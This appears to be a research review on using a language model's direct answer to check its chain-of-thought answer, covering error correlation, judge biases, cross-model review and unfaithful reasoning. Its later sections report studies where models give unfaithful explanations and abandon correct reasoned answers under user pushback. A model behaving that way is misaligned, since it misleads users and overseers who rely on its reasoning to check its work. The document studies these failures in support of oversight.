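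A small vote can also give most of the accuracy gain of a large one with much less computation. When Yu and colleagues tested Qwen2.5-7B on GSM8K, its accuracy was about 79% with one chain, 81.6% with a vote of six and 81.9% with a vote of 32. They chose six by measuring error correlation on four chains per question and stopping where another chain would add little. Voting is not a good substitute for reasoning. In *Reasoning Concentrates Errors*, the non-reasoning models gained an average of 3.5 points on MATH-500 from eight votes, but they started at 84% to 90%, while the reasoning models scored about 95% to 96% with a single answer.

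Routing saves a smaller share of reasoning tokens than the share of chains it skips. In the experiment by Lewis-Lim and colleagues, GPT-OSS-20B skipped reasoning on 32% of items but saved only 13% of the extra tokens that reasoning uses, while Qwen3-32B skipped it on 26% and saved 19%. The questions routed to direct answers tend to be ones that would have needed little reasoning anyway. Savings also shrink as questions get harder. For the reward model, routing cut the average time per judgement by 44% on RewardBench but by only 9.5% on the harder JudgeBench.

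## When disagreement is a useful warning

A direct answer takes much less compute than a chain of thought, so software could request one every time as a check and flag any question where the two answers differ. On a flagged yes/no question, one of the answers must be wrong. But reasoned answers are usually better, so many flags will only reveal mistakes in direct answers that nobody was going to use. The flag is a useful warning if the reasoned answer is wrong more often on flagged questions than on the others.

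### The condition for two options

In the notation of the joint outcome table, the two answers differ on a share *b* + *c* of the items, and the reasoned answer is wrong on *c* of these. They agree on *a* + *d*, and the reasoned answer is wrong on *d* of those. A flag therefore signals a likelier error when

*c*/(*b* + *c*) > *d*/(*a* + *d*)

Multiplying out gives *ac* + *cd* > *bd* + *cd*, and so

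*ac* > *bd*

An equivalent condition is *c*/(*c* + *d*) > *b*/(*a* + *b*). The left side is the catch rate, the share of reasoned errors that the flag catches. The right side is the false-alarm rate, the share of correct reasoned answers that it flags. When the condition holds, the flag also finds more errors than checking the same number of items at random, since a random check of 20% of the items finds 20% of the errors on average.

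Errors are positively correlated when *ad* > *bc*, which can hold even when disagreement is a useful warning (*ac* > *bd*). In the invented table with 600, 250, 50 and 100 items, *ad* is 60,000 and *bc* is 12,500, so the errors are clearly correlated. Disagreement is still a useful warning, but only slightly, because *ac* is 30,000 and *bd* is 25,000. If the items have two options, the reasoned answer is wrong on 16.7% of items where the two answers disagree and 14.3% of the rest.

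The gap in accuracy matters as much as the correlation. If the modes are equally accurate, *b* equals *c* and the condition becomes *a* > *d*, which holds for any model that is right more than half the time, however strongly its errors are correlated. If direct answers are much worse, *b* is large and false alarms swamp the real ones. For a reasoned error rate *r* below one-half and a direct error rate *s*, the condition sets a limit on how often the direct answer may be wrong when the reasoned answer is:

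*d*/*r* < (1 − *r* − *s*)/(1 − 2*r*)

In the invented table, the limit is 71% and the actual figure is 67%. When direct answers are wrong more than half the time, even independent errors exceed the limit. This applies to the 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 judge that Jayarao and colleagues tested on Chat Hard, which answered 46.6% correctly without reasoning and 60.1% with it. Unless the errors of the two methods are negatively correlated, checking the answers where they disagree can't beat checking at random.

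### How many errors the flag catches

The judging benchmarks have two options, so their joint outcome tables give the flag's performance directly. The first five rows below use counts from Wu, Zhang and colleagues, and the last four use counts from Jayarao and colleagues.

| Benchmark | Items flagged | Reasoned errors caught | Reasoned answer wrong when flagged | Wrong when not flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
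| RewardBench, joint outcome table | 18% | 86% | 37% | 1% |
| RewardBench, switching analysis | 10% | 36% | 28% | 6% |
| RM-Bench | 16% | 35% | 26% | 9% |
| JudgeBench, joint outcome table | 44% | 65% | 41% | 17% |
| JudgeBench, switching analysis | 31% | 44% | 38% | 23% |
| Chat | 4% | 46% | 41% | 2% |
| Chat Hard | 26% | 19% | 15% | 23% |
| Safety | 9% | 22% | 31% | 11% |
| Reasoning | 18% | 48% | 9% | 2% |

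Excluding the two doubtful rows, checking the items where the two answers disagree catches between about a fifth and a half of the chain-of-thought errors. The row that shows 86% of errors caught by checking 18% of items relies on counts that conflict with the rest of the paper. The more believable figures give 36%.

Error correlation (φ) is a poor guide to where disagreement is a useful warning. Safety has the highest φ of the four categories (0.64), yet the risk of an error there nearly triples when the two answers disagree. Chat Hard has a lower φ (0.44), but disagreement there is misleading as a warning.

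The Chat Hard percentages are consistent with 910 judgements. The flag picks out 241 of them, including 36 reasoned errors, while a random 241 would include about 51. The direct judge disagreed with 29% of the correct reasoned verdicts but only 19% of the wrong ones. By the formula above, the flag is useful only if the direct verdict is wrong on less than 68% of the reasoned errors, and it was wrong on 81%.

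Many of these pairs seem to need reasoning, which produces false alarms, and both modes get others wrong, which produces no alarm. The difference between 15% and 23% may also be partly due to chance. The judge saw each pair in both orders, and if the two verdicts on a pair count as one, the difference is only about two standard errors.

In the four-type example with yes/no questions, disagreement flags 30% of items and catches 32% of the errors in reasoned answers, which is hardly better than checking 30% of items at random. Multi-step items account for 69% of the flags but only 5% of the errors caught. Ignoring flags on those items would reduce the share of items flagged to 9% and still catch 31% of all errors. So a direct answer is a much better check on questions that the model can answer reasonably well without step-by-step reasoning.

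Zhang's questions about overlapping shapes are an extreme case. Qwen3-VL-32B was more accurate on them when it answered directly than when it reasoned first. Flagging the questions where its two answers disagreed, about 13% of the total, would catch 97% of the errors it made with reasoning. On the harder set, the same method would catch only 20 of the 88 errors that Claude Opus 5.5 made when reasoning at its lowest setting.

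### More than two options

With more options, two wrong answers can also disagree, and then the flag catches a reasoned error even though the direct answer is no better. Split *d* into *d*₁, where both modes give the same wrong answer, and *d*₂, where they give different ones. The flag goes up on *b* + *c* + *d*₂ of the items, and the condition becomes

*a*(*c* + *d*₂) > *b* × *d*₁

This condition is easier to meet. If only 60 of the 100 joint failures in the invented table have matching answers, disagreement flags 90 of the 150 reasoned errors instead of 50. The reasoned answer is then wrong on 26% of flagged items and 9% of the others.

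In Wu, Xu and colleagues' published counts for R1-7B on MATH-500, the thinking and no-thinking answers differ on 24% of problems, and those problems include 71% of the thinking errors. For R1-32B on GSM8K, the answers differ on 6% of problems, which include 56% of the thinking errors. But the no-thinking replies contained worked solutions. Strictly direct answers to such problems are often wrong, so disagreement would be far more common. On the multi-step arithmetic where Llama 3.1 8B was almost never right directly, the two answers would differ on nearly every item, and disagreement would be useless as a warning.

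Wrong answers can match often even when a question has many options. In *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, with thinking turned on, two wrong answers from Qwen3-8B matched 77% of the time on GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions with four options, and 75% of the time on MMLU-Pro, which has ten. They matched less often on open-ended problems, at 51% on MATH-500 and 26% on AIME competition problems. The flag depends on how often wrong answers with thinking match wrong answers without it, which the paper doesn't measure.

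### Answers that change during the reasoning

A change of answer partway through the reasoning is a similar warning sign. In *Chain-of-Probe*, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) ran much the same test as Datta and colleagues, recording each model's most probable option before any reasoning and after each sentence of it. They tested four models, all now old (Vicuna 7B and three sizes of Llama 2), on multiple-choice questions from MMLU and BIG-Bench Hard.

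Accuracy was higher on both tests when the option stayed the same from start to finish. The last column below is calculated from the published figures.

| Model and test | Answer changed at some point | Accuracy if it never changed | Accuracy if it changed | Share of all errors on changed items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 7B, MMLU | 57% | 64% | 42% | 68% |
| Llama 2 70B, MMLU | 48% | 86% | 39% | 80% |
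| Vicuna 7B, BIG-Bench Hard | 88% | 43% | 40% | 89% |
| Llama 2 70B, BIG-Bench Hard | 74% | 85% | 54% | 90% |

For Llama 2 70B on MMLU, checking only the items where the model changed its answer would find 80% of the errors while checking 48% of the items. For Vicuna on BIG-Bench Hard, it would be no better than checking items at random. Changed answers also include cases where the model left its first answer and later returned to it, which a disagreement flag would miss.

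Wang, Zeng and colleagues found more changes from wrong to right than from right to wrong, so these figures don't mean that changing an answer makes it worse. The researchers attribute the lower accuracy of changed answers to difficulty, since models tend to settle easy questions at once. Disagreement can still warn of errors without causing them, as long as it occurs more often when the answer is wrong.

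A stable answer is weak evidence that the reasoning behind it is sound. GPT-4 graded the chains on a set of school science questions and found a mistake in about 20% of the chains that had a right final answer. Wang, Zeng and colleagues then trained a simple classifier to find faulty chains from changes in the model's confidence. The classifier labeled 109 faulty chains from Llama 2 7B as sound, and in 89.9% of them the answer had never changed.

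### When agreement is misleading

Agreement between answers is reassuring only if answers that agree are more likely to be right. In *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, Ding (2026) examined this for repeated answers from one model. Fifty-three participants from a graduate computer science course drew 50 answers per question from three sizes of GPT-4.1, using GPQA-Diamond and AIME. The rank correlation between how much the answers agreed and whether the majority was right was positive in all 12 comparisons, but only between 0.20 and 0.59.

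The largest model's answers agreed most often, but their agreement was the least reliable sign that they were correct. At least 80% of its answers matched on 77% of the GPQA results, and the majority answer was wrong in 48% of those cases. For GPT-4.1 mini, the majority answer was wrong in 39% of cases with this level of agreement when the prompt was plain, and in 28% when it asked for a chain of thought.

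The audit's 265,000 answers cover only 394 questions. Participants wrote their own prompts and nobody recorded the exact model versions, although a rerun on 48 questions with known versions gave similar results. GPT-4.1 is also an older model without a built-in thinking mode. In *Reasoning Concentrates Errors*, agreement among eight answers was a better guide to correctness. For Qwen3-8B with thinking on, a right answer had more agreement than a wrong one about 92% of the time on MATH-500 and 81% on four other benchmarks. Those benchmarks mix easy and hard questions, which agreement separates well. Agreement is much less useful on a test like GPQA, where GPT-4.1 was confident on almost every question and right only half the time.

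The two modes sometimes agree because of an option's position rather than its content. When Ding shuffled the options on 48 GPQA questions, GPT-4.1 mini kept the same majority answer in only 35% of cases. If both modes lean towards the same letter, they will agree for that reason alone. Giving the direct mode the options in a different order might expose some of these cases and would take almost no extra compute.

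Shuffling won't help when both modes get the content wrong. *Trust, but Don't Verify* (2026) studied how much reports from various sources influence a model, using three Claude 4.5 models and Qwen3-32B with thinking on and off. In every model and both modes, sources with impossible statistics had almost as much influence as sources with valid ones. Flagging disagreements between the modes would rarely reveal this kind of mistake.

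### Compared with a second chain or stated confidence

The usual measure for comparing warning signs is AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen right answer looks safer than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5. For a yes/no flag such as disagreement, AUROC equals (1 + catch rate − false-alarm rate)/2. This gives 0.61 on RM-Bench, 0.64 on RewardBench and 0.58 on JudgeBench, using the switching analysis for the last two. Across the four categories from Jayarao and colleagues, AUROC ranges from 0.45 for Chat Hard to 0.72 for Chat.

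In *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models*, Del, Kängsepp and colleagues (2026) tested two alternatives to comparing a reasoned answer with a direct one. They measured agreement between several reasoned answers and a confidence score that the model wrote after its answer, using three open reasoning models of up to 30 billion parameters. When there are only two reasoned answers, measuring agreement also flags disagreement, but it checks the first answer against another reasoned answer instead of a direct one.

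| Subject | Stated confidence, one chain | Agreement, two chains | Both combined, two chains | Stated confidence, eight chains | Agreement, eight chains |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.79 |
| Other sciences | 0.74 | 0.67 | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.76 |
| Humanities | 0.69 | 0.63 | 0.75 | 0.73 | 0.71 |

The tasks and models differ too much for a strict ranking, but comparing against a direct answer takes less compute and doesn't look much less useful than comparing against a second chain of thought. It is much less useful in the four-type example, because a second reasoned answer flags only 11.5% of items there and catches 37% of the errors.

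Del and colleagues also combined agreement between chains with stated confidence, using a plain average of the two signals. In all three subjects, the combined score from two chains beat either signal alone from eight chains. The exact weights hardly mattered.

The same appears to hold for the low-compute flag, based on the reward model's published counts. The table below uses the switching analysis, pools the three benchmarks, and separates the items on which fast mode's confidence was high enough to skip slow mode. Some counts are estimates from rounded accuracies.

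| Fast and slow verdicts | Share of items | Slow verdict wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Agree, fast mode confident | 38% | 3% |
| Agree, fast mode unsure | 47% | 13% |
| Disagree | 14% | 28% |

On this pooled data, the disagreement flag alone has an AUROC of about 0.62, and fast-mode confidence alone has about 0.65. The three groups together give about 0.71, though part of the gain may come from pooling an easy benchmark with a hard one. Still, a direct answer provides both signals without extra computation, so it makes sense to use both.

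How well stated confidence works depends heavily on the model. *Verbal Confidence Saturation in 3-9B Open-Weight Instruction-Tuned LLMs* (2026) reports AUROCs of only 0.53 to 0.68, because the models gave nearly every answer the top score. Most of the joint outcome tables come from models of about that size. By contrast, *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (Meyer, Rossi and colleagues, 2026) reports AUROCs of 0.96 for DeepSeek Flash and 0.94 for Claude Sonnet 5 on short factual questions. Using agreement with three further answers instead gave 0.77 and 0.79, and in six of the 17 errors all three repeated the mistake. These numbers are rough because there were so few errors, on 99 questions per model. Rewording the request for a confidence score also moved 4% to 9% of answers across a threshold of 0.8. Ding compared the same kinds of signal on 50 GPQA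 questions and found that none was clearly better.

A signal can also be good for finding hard questions but bad for identifying which answer to a given question is right. In *Reliable Chain-of-Thought via Prefix Consistency*, Iwase, Ichihara and colleagues (2026) compared right and wrong answers to the same question, and stated confidence scored only 0.44 to 0.61 at distinguishing them. Their own check cuts a chain three-quarters of the way through and has the model rewrite the ending. For GPT-OSS-120B on science olympiad problems, right answers reappeared 66% of the time and wrong ones 22%. Across five models and four benchmarks, this check scored between 0.54 and 0.80 and was the best signal in 15 of 20 cases. It requires generating roughly a quarter of a chain, far more than a direct answer. The figures exclude questions that a model always gets wrong, and any check based on repetition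 misses those errors.

### Withholding, reviewing or switching

The evidence best supports using disagreement to flag items for human review. On a two-option task, a reviewer who always finds the right answer would raise accuracy to exactly the oracle level, because one mode is right and the other wrong on every flagged item. On RM-Bench, reviewing the flagged 16% would raise accuracy from 88.0% to 92.2%, compared with 89.9% for reviewing a random 16%, but almost two-thirds of the errors would remain. On Chat Hard, random review would do better, reaching 84.4% against 82.8% for flagged review. Anyone planning to rely on the flag should therefore first check that *ac* > *bd* on a labelled sample of their own questions. These figures also assume a perfect reviewer, and neither of the two judging studies tested the flag with real reviewers.

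Withholding flagged answers is harder to justify, because most of them are right. On RM-Bench, it would remove 331 wrong answers and 952 right ones, raising the accuracy of the remaining answers from 88% to 91%. This is justified only if a wrong answer does at least 2.9 times as much harm as a right one does good, which may be true of medical advice but probably not of a quiz. In Safety, the threshold is 2.3. In Chat Hard, withholding would lower the accuracy of the remaining answers from 79% to 77%.

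The evidence doesn't support switching to the direct answer when the two answers disagree. Switching at every disagreement gives the direct answer to every question, which makes the reasoning useless. In all the judging results above, the reasoned answer was right on more than half of the flagged items, and on 91% of them in Reasoning. Switching would have helped Qwen3-VL-32B on the overlapping shapes, where the direct answer was right in about three-quarters of the disagreements, but anyone who knew that beforehand would have skipped the reasoning.

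## Checking a model with itself or with another model

Developers increasingly use language models to review language model output, because there is too much for people to read. The reviewer can be the same model, run in its other mode (chain-of-thought or direct) or in a fresh conversation, or a different model. The cause of the errors largely determines which reviewer finds more wrong or biased outputs.

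A model that reviews contract summaries can make different kinds of error. It might misread 2031 as 2013, a random slip that it probably wouldn't repeat. It might accept a clause that became illegal after its training ended, which is an error from missing knowledge. It might also tend to rate long summaries above short ones regardless of content, which is a systematic bias.

Almost any second check can expose a slip, even another answer in the same mode. Missing knowledge is harder to expose because both modes use the same weights. Reasoning can recover a fact that the model has encoded but failed to recall, but checking a fact it never learned requires a document or a model that knows more. Reasoned answers will expose a bias towards long summaries if only the direct answers have it. If both modes share the bias, their answers will agree, and the agreement will look like confirmation.

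### Judges with planted cues

To test for biases, Jayarao and colleagues took 1,000 samples from RewardBench, changed something that shouldn't matter, and checked whether their Qwen3-4B judge changed its verdict. They swapped the order of the two responses, or added a sentence saying that 90% of people preferred one of them, that ChatGPT or a human expert wrote it, or that its author belonged to some demographic group. The distraction test added a sentence about the author volunteering at an animal shelter. In the length test, another model padded the worse response. The table shows 100% minus the published consistency scores.

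| Change | Verdict changed, no thinking | Verdict changed, thinking |
|---|---|---|
| Order of responses | 16.6% | 8.7% |
| Popular opinion | 13.5% | 8.2% |
| Named source | 8.8% | 6.8% |
| Demographic group | 12.2% | 6.8% |
| Animal shelter | 10.8% | 6.2% |
| Padding (two categories only) | 26.1% | 16.5% |

Thinking made the judge's verdicts steadier in every row. The animal shelter sentence is a useful baseline because it is unrelated to quality or popularity, yet it changed almost as many verdicts as the sentence about popular opinion. Without thinking, naming a prestigious source changed fewer verdicts than the shelter sentence did, and with thinking it changed barely more. Most of the improvement therefore seems to be general steadiness rather than resistance to particular biases. Both modes sampled at random, so some verdicts would have changed even without a cue.

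These rates are separate for each mode, so they don't show whether the same cue misled both modes on the same pairs. The paper's joint outcome table covers only ordinary judgements. Padding changed 26.1% of verdicts in one mode and 16.5% in the other, so it could have changed both verdicts on anywhere from 0% to 16.5% of pairs. At the upper end, comparing a reasoned verdict with the direct one would never reveal that padding had changed the reasoned verdict.

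A reviewer can check for position bias by swapping the responses and asking the model again. Changing the model may not help, because many models share this bias. In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) tested judges from four families of open-weight models and found that 55.4% of verdicts reversed when the responses were swapped. Random verdicts would reverse half the time, so the higher rate means that the judges were often choosing a position. Kohli found that all nine judges in a panel leaned towards the first response on RewardBench, despite an instruction not to.

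Better instructions can also correct errors that both modes make. In the Safety category, where the errors of Qwen3-4B's two modes were most strongly correlated, the judge was right 84.2% of the time without thinking and 87.7% with it. When Jayarao and colleagues gave the non-thinking judge a list of criteria for a good response, its accuracy rose to 95.3%. Both modes had failed on 9.6% of these judgements, but the judge with the list failed on only 4.7%, so the list must have corrected at least half of the shared failures. The model could evidently judge those pairs but had applied the wrong standard. However, Jayarao and colleagues wrote separate criteria for each part of RewardBench, and a reviewer of new material might not have a list that fits it as well.

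### How alike different models are

Different models also share many errors, which can limit the benefit of using a reviewer from another company instead of a second mode of the same model. Kim and colleagues compared 71 models on the HELM leaderboard. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% for random choices. On a Hugging Face leaderboard with 349 models, the average was 42%, compared with 12.7% for random choices.

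Two models were more likely to give the same wrong answer if they came from the same company, had the same architecture or were similar in size. More accurate models also matched more often, even after the researchers accounted for those factors. In an extreme case, a Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, though Kim and colleagues knew of no published connection between them. A user who chooses a reviewer from a different company could therefore still get nearly the same model.

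A model that marks other models against its own answers will accept every mistake that it also makes. Kim and colleagues found that such judges overrated models less accurate than themselves, especially ones from the same company, and underrated more accurate models.

Goel and colleagues found a similar bias when judges marked free-text answers without an answer key. Qwen2.5-72B accepted 71% of the answers from its smaller relative Qwen2.5-7B but only 67% from Llama-3.1-70B, although Llama scored higher on the multiple-choice version of the questions (51% against 41%). Across nine judges, judges gave higher marks to models with a higher CAPA, a measure of how much a model's answers overlap with the judge's beyond chance, even after controlling for accuracy (partial correlations between 0.35 and 0.65).

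They also sorted 130 models by accuracy and compared each with models of similar accuracy from other developers. More accurate models made more similar mistakes. In another experiment, a strong model trained on a weaker model's labels learned more on tasks where the two had made different mistakes. These are all correlations, and Goel and colleagues point out that showing a cause would require making a model less similar without making it less capable. Both studies date from 2025, so newer models may follow a different trend.

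### Panels of judges

Kohli's panel had nine judges from seven model families. On three sets of questions about how sentences relate, and on RewardBench, the nine were worth between 2.0 and 2.5 independent votes. Their majority vote beat the best single judge by 0.2 points on one set, MNLI, and lost to it by 2.5 to 6.5 points on the other three. (Finding out which judge is best requires labelled questions, of course.)

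All nine judges agreed on 319 of the 1,000 MNLI items, but they were wrong on 9.1% of those. Correlation was only slightly lower between judges from different model families (average φ about 0.39) than between judges from the same family (about 0.44). The most correlated pair, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, came from different families and had a φ of 0.60.

Kohli repeated the MNLI test with the judges using chain-of-thought instead of giving one-word answers. The average φ between models rose from 0.39 to 0.46, and the panel's accuracy fell from 72.0% to 69.2%. Reasoning can therefore make models more alike. MNLI may be unusual, since it is also the dataset on which Chen and colleagues found that reasoning lowered most models' accuracy.

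Adding judges doesn't solve the problem. In *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, Li, Yu and Li (2026) tested 32 judges on the same kinds of sentence questions. When they scored answers as right or wrong, the panel was worth only 2.0 to 2.2 votes. When they measured how well it reproduced the split of opinion among 100 people, it was worth 2.3 to 3.8 human annotators.

Choosing different judges helped a little. The researchers started with the five or seven most accurate judges and replaced at most two of them. The best swaps replaced judges ranked in the top six for accuracy with ones ranked 15th or lower, yet the panel's accuracy rose by 0.1 to 1.1 points because the strong judges had been repeating each other's errors. Finding such swaps requires labelled questions.

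*LLMs as a Jury* (Liu, 2026) compared several ways of choosing among 12 candidate answers that Qwen3-235B generated for each problem. Liu got much better results from four models that each solved the problem once, without seeing the others' work.

| Benchmark | Majority of the 12 | One model scores the 12 | Four models vote | Oracle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME-2024 | 36.7% | 30.0% | 56.7% | 56.7% |
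| OlympiadBench | 65.4% | 62.2% | 72.6% | 79.1% |
| GPQA | 33.3% | 26.3% | 35.9% | 53.0% |
| MMLU-Pro | 43.8% | 43.9% | 46.2% | 48.9% |

Liu's results differ from Kohli's partly because the baselines differ. Liu measured four models together against repeated answers from one model, while Kohli measured nine together against the best of the nine. The answer format also matters. The jury gained most on competition mathematics, where wrong answers can be almost any number and rarely match. When there are only three options, as in MNLI, wrong answers often match.

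Liu's formula for the errors that a vote can't expose makes this clearer. It gives the probability that all *M* models choose the same wrong answer:

*sᴹ* × E[(1 − *p*)*ᴹ*]

Here *p* is the probability that a model gets the question right, which varies by question, and *s* is the probability that a model picks the most tempting wrong answer when it is wrong. Suppose four models are each right 80% of the time, their errors have a correlation of 0.5, and *p* follows a beta distribution. All four are then wrong on 7.0% of questions, compared with 0.16% if their errors were independent. They all give the same wrong answer on 0.4% of questions if *s* is 0.5, and on 4.6% if *s* is 0.9. In Liu's data, all the models gave the same wrong answer on none of the AIME problems, 3.0% of GPQA questions and 14.3% of MMLU-Pro questions.

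### Comparisons on the same items

The φ values between two modes of one model mostly come from different questions than the φ values between two models, so it would be wrong to rank them against each other. A fair comparison needs one model's direct answers, the same model's reasoned answers and a second model's answers to the same items. Nobody seems to have published such a comparison. Kohli's records could provide it for nine models, because each answered the same MNLI items both directly and with reasoning, but Kohli reports only the correlations between models.

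In Liu's data, the average error correlation on the same problems was 0.68 between repeated answers from one model, 0.52 between models of one family and 0.47 between models of different families. Errors were therefore less correlated between different models than between repeated answers from the same model. Switching modes also lowered the correlation for R1-7B, but that was measured on other problems, so we can't tell from these figures whether a second model would have lowered it further.

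In *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges*, Jayarao and colleagues gave the non-thinking Qwen3-4B judge a reference answer written by Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a stronger model, and compared its accuracy with that of the same judge when thinking. On Chat Hard, the reference raised accuracy from 60.1% to 70.3%, but thinking raised it to 78.8%. The reference gave higher accuracy than thinking only on Safety, and only slightly (90.0% against 87.7%). Safety was also the category where the two modes' errors were most strongly correlated.

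Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, compared how well two reviewers found the same errors. Claude Opus 4.6 produced 30 samples of code, tutorials and presentation scripts, each with five planted errors. Claude in a fresh conversation found 56 of the 150 errors, and GPT-5.4, with the same instructions, found 64. They found 35 of the same errors and both missed 65. If their misses had been independent, they would both have missed about 54. The correlation between their misses (φ) was about 0.31.

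Adding GPT-5.4's review to Claude's raised the total from 56 errors to 85, while adding a second review by Claude raised it only to 64. But Claude's other two reviews found 37 and 29 errors, so GPT-5.4 may have added more because it was the better reviewer. On 29 of the 30 pieces, two reviews by GPT-5.4 found 76 errors and one review from each model found 82, a difference that could be due to chance.

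Claude was better at reviewing its own code, but GPT-5.4 was better at reviewing Claude's tutorials. These results are somewhat uncertain because Song's automatic scoring could credit a reviewer for pointing to the right line without identifying the error.

### Leniency towards a model's own errors

A model may also be a poor judge of its own work because it is more likely to accept its own mistakes. *Verification Mirage* (2026) tested this on medical questions about images by having every model check every model's answers, with authorship hidden. It reports that each model was more likely to accept its own wrong answers than those of other models, after adjusting for how lenient each model was overall and how hard each model's errors were to spot.

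In *Hard2Verify* (2025), Gemini 2.5 Pro was worse at finding errors in its own mathematics than in that of two other models. GPT-5 also did worst on Gemini's mathematics, so Gemini's errors may just have been subtle, rather than a blind spot specific to Gemini. *Variation in Verification* (2025) supports this explanation. Across 15 models, the errors of weaker ones were easier to catch, partly because weak models contradict themselves more often. A strong model's errors may therefore get past any reviewer, including a model from another developer.

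Having the judge reason first doesn't reliably remove the leniency. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) reports that chain-of-thought reduced judges' preference for their own answers in some cases but seemed to increase it in Qwen models. Using a sibling model as the judge doesn't avoid the problem either, since judges in the study by Awuni and colleagues favoured responses from their own model family by 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points.

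### What a changed answer says about the reasoning

A reviewer can learn more from a chain of thought than from an answer alone, if the text reflects how the model reached the answer. Comparing the model's direct answer with its chain-of-thought answer seems like a simple test of this, because if the answer changes when the model reasons, the reasoning must have mattered.

If a model's chain-of-thought answer differs from its direct answer by more than sampling noise, then writing the text changed the answer, but the stated reasons may not have. On the invented language MiniSCAN, for example, models often reached the right answer after stating the wrong rule. When the two answers match, the model may have settled on its answer before reasoning, or it may have reached the same answer in two different ways.

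Changing the question can reveal more than switching between chain-of-thought and direct answers. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues, 2026) asked 15 models pairs of questions such as "Is X south of Y?" and "Is Y south of X?". When asked whether a river in India was south of a salt flat in Argentina, Gemini 2.5 Flash compared hemispheres and correctly said no. When asked the reverse, it usually said no again, in one case arguing that places on different continents can't meaningfully be south of each other. Each argument sounds reasonable on its own, and the problem becomes clear only when the two are compared.

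Arcuschin and colleagues sampled ten answers to each question. They counted a pair of questions as unfaithful if accuracy differed by at least 50 percentage points between the two versions and the difference matched a general lean towards yes or no. Of 4,834 pairs, 13.5% were unfaithful for GPT-4o-mini, compared with 0.04% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with thinking. A lean towards "no" could also affect direct answers, so direct and chain-of-thought answers would agree even though the written argument wasn't the real basis for either. The wording might also change which facts a model recalls, although the researchers found signs of the lean inside models before the reasoning began. They add that a model can pass this test and still give an inaccurate account of its reasoning.

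A model can also reason correctly and then give a different answer. Li, Krishnan and Padman (2026), in *The Chain Holds, the Answer Folds*, asked Qwen3-32B a question and then pushed back eight times, for example by expressing doubt, citing experts or suggesting a wrong answer. In one case, when asked "Are you sure?" about a question on tonsils, the model worked through it again and concluded that its earlier answer, C, was right, but then answered D.

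In a separate run, Qwen3-32B read only the reasoning and identified the answer the reasoning supported. GPT-4o gave the same answer as Qwen3-32B in 86 of 100 cases where right reasoning came before a wrong answer. The counts below come from the published percentages and cover the first time each right answer became wrong.

| Questions and mode | Answers that gave way | Reasoning still right | Reasoning wrong or unclear |
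|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Consistency, thinking | 67 | 34 | 33 |
| MT-Consistency, no thinking | 179 | 23 | 156 |
| MMLU-Pro, thinking | 40 | 20 | 20 |
| MMLU-Pro, no thinking | 82 | 12 | 70 |

Li and colleagues emphasise that the reasoning was still right in half of the failures with thinking on, compared with 13% to 15% with it off, and conclude that reasoning creates the mismatch. The counts suggest a less dramatic reading. On MT-Consistency, a set of general-knowledge questions, thinking raised the number of mismatches from 23 to 34 but cut the other failures from 156 to 33. Most of the increase in the percentage comes from the drop in other failures, because thinking made the model much less likely to abandon a right answer under pressure.

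Li and colleagues also looked at the probability of each answer letter just before the model wrote one. In 84% of the mismatches, the right letter was the most probable. They think something later in the process overrode it, often a wrong letter suggested by the user. Some cases could be due to chance in sampling, since they selected replies in which the model had written the wrong letter.

A mismatch between a model's reasoning and its answer is a good warning sign, but the answer shouldn't automatically be changed to follow the reasoning. When Li and colleagues had the model rewrite its answer to match its reasoning, the rewrite corrected 13% of the MT-Consistency answers on which it was triggered and harmed 56%. They suggest that after so much pushback from the user, the reasoning mentions both the right option and the user's, and the rewritten answer can adopt either. Asking the question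 again in a new conversation would remove this pressure, and either a direct answer or a chain-of-thought answer could then serve as the check.

### Choosing a reviewer

Checking a model's chain-of-thought answer against its own direct answer adds little computation, and a company that already runs the model doesn't have to send confidential material to a second supplier. The model also makes some different errors in the two modes. On RewardBench's Reasoning pairs, for example, the order of the responses mainly affected the direct verdicts.

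*VeriHarness* (2026) lists other ways a model can improve its own work without changing its weights. As a reviewer, it can compare several attempts and investigate their differences, focus on one claim at a time, look up a source or repeat a calculation, and follow checklists based on past failures. A direct answer without reasoning allows only the first of these, in a limited form. The list of safety criteria that corrected so many shared errors is an example of such a checklist.

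The main argument against checking a model with itself is that its training gave both modes the same gaps and many of the same biases. It may also be impossible with the strongest models, since several no longer let users turn reasoning off. A different model can fill some of the gaps, but it has gaps of its own. In Song's experiment, the reviewers from other companies raised 1,995 false alarms, and 136 of these seem to have occurred because gaps in the reviewers' knowledge led them to report that an existing feature or tool did not exist.

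One way to combine the two checks is to run the second mode on every case and a different model on a sample of the cases where both modes agree. In the Safety category, 78% of the reasoned judge's errors were in cases where both modes agreed.
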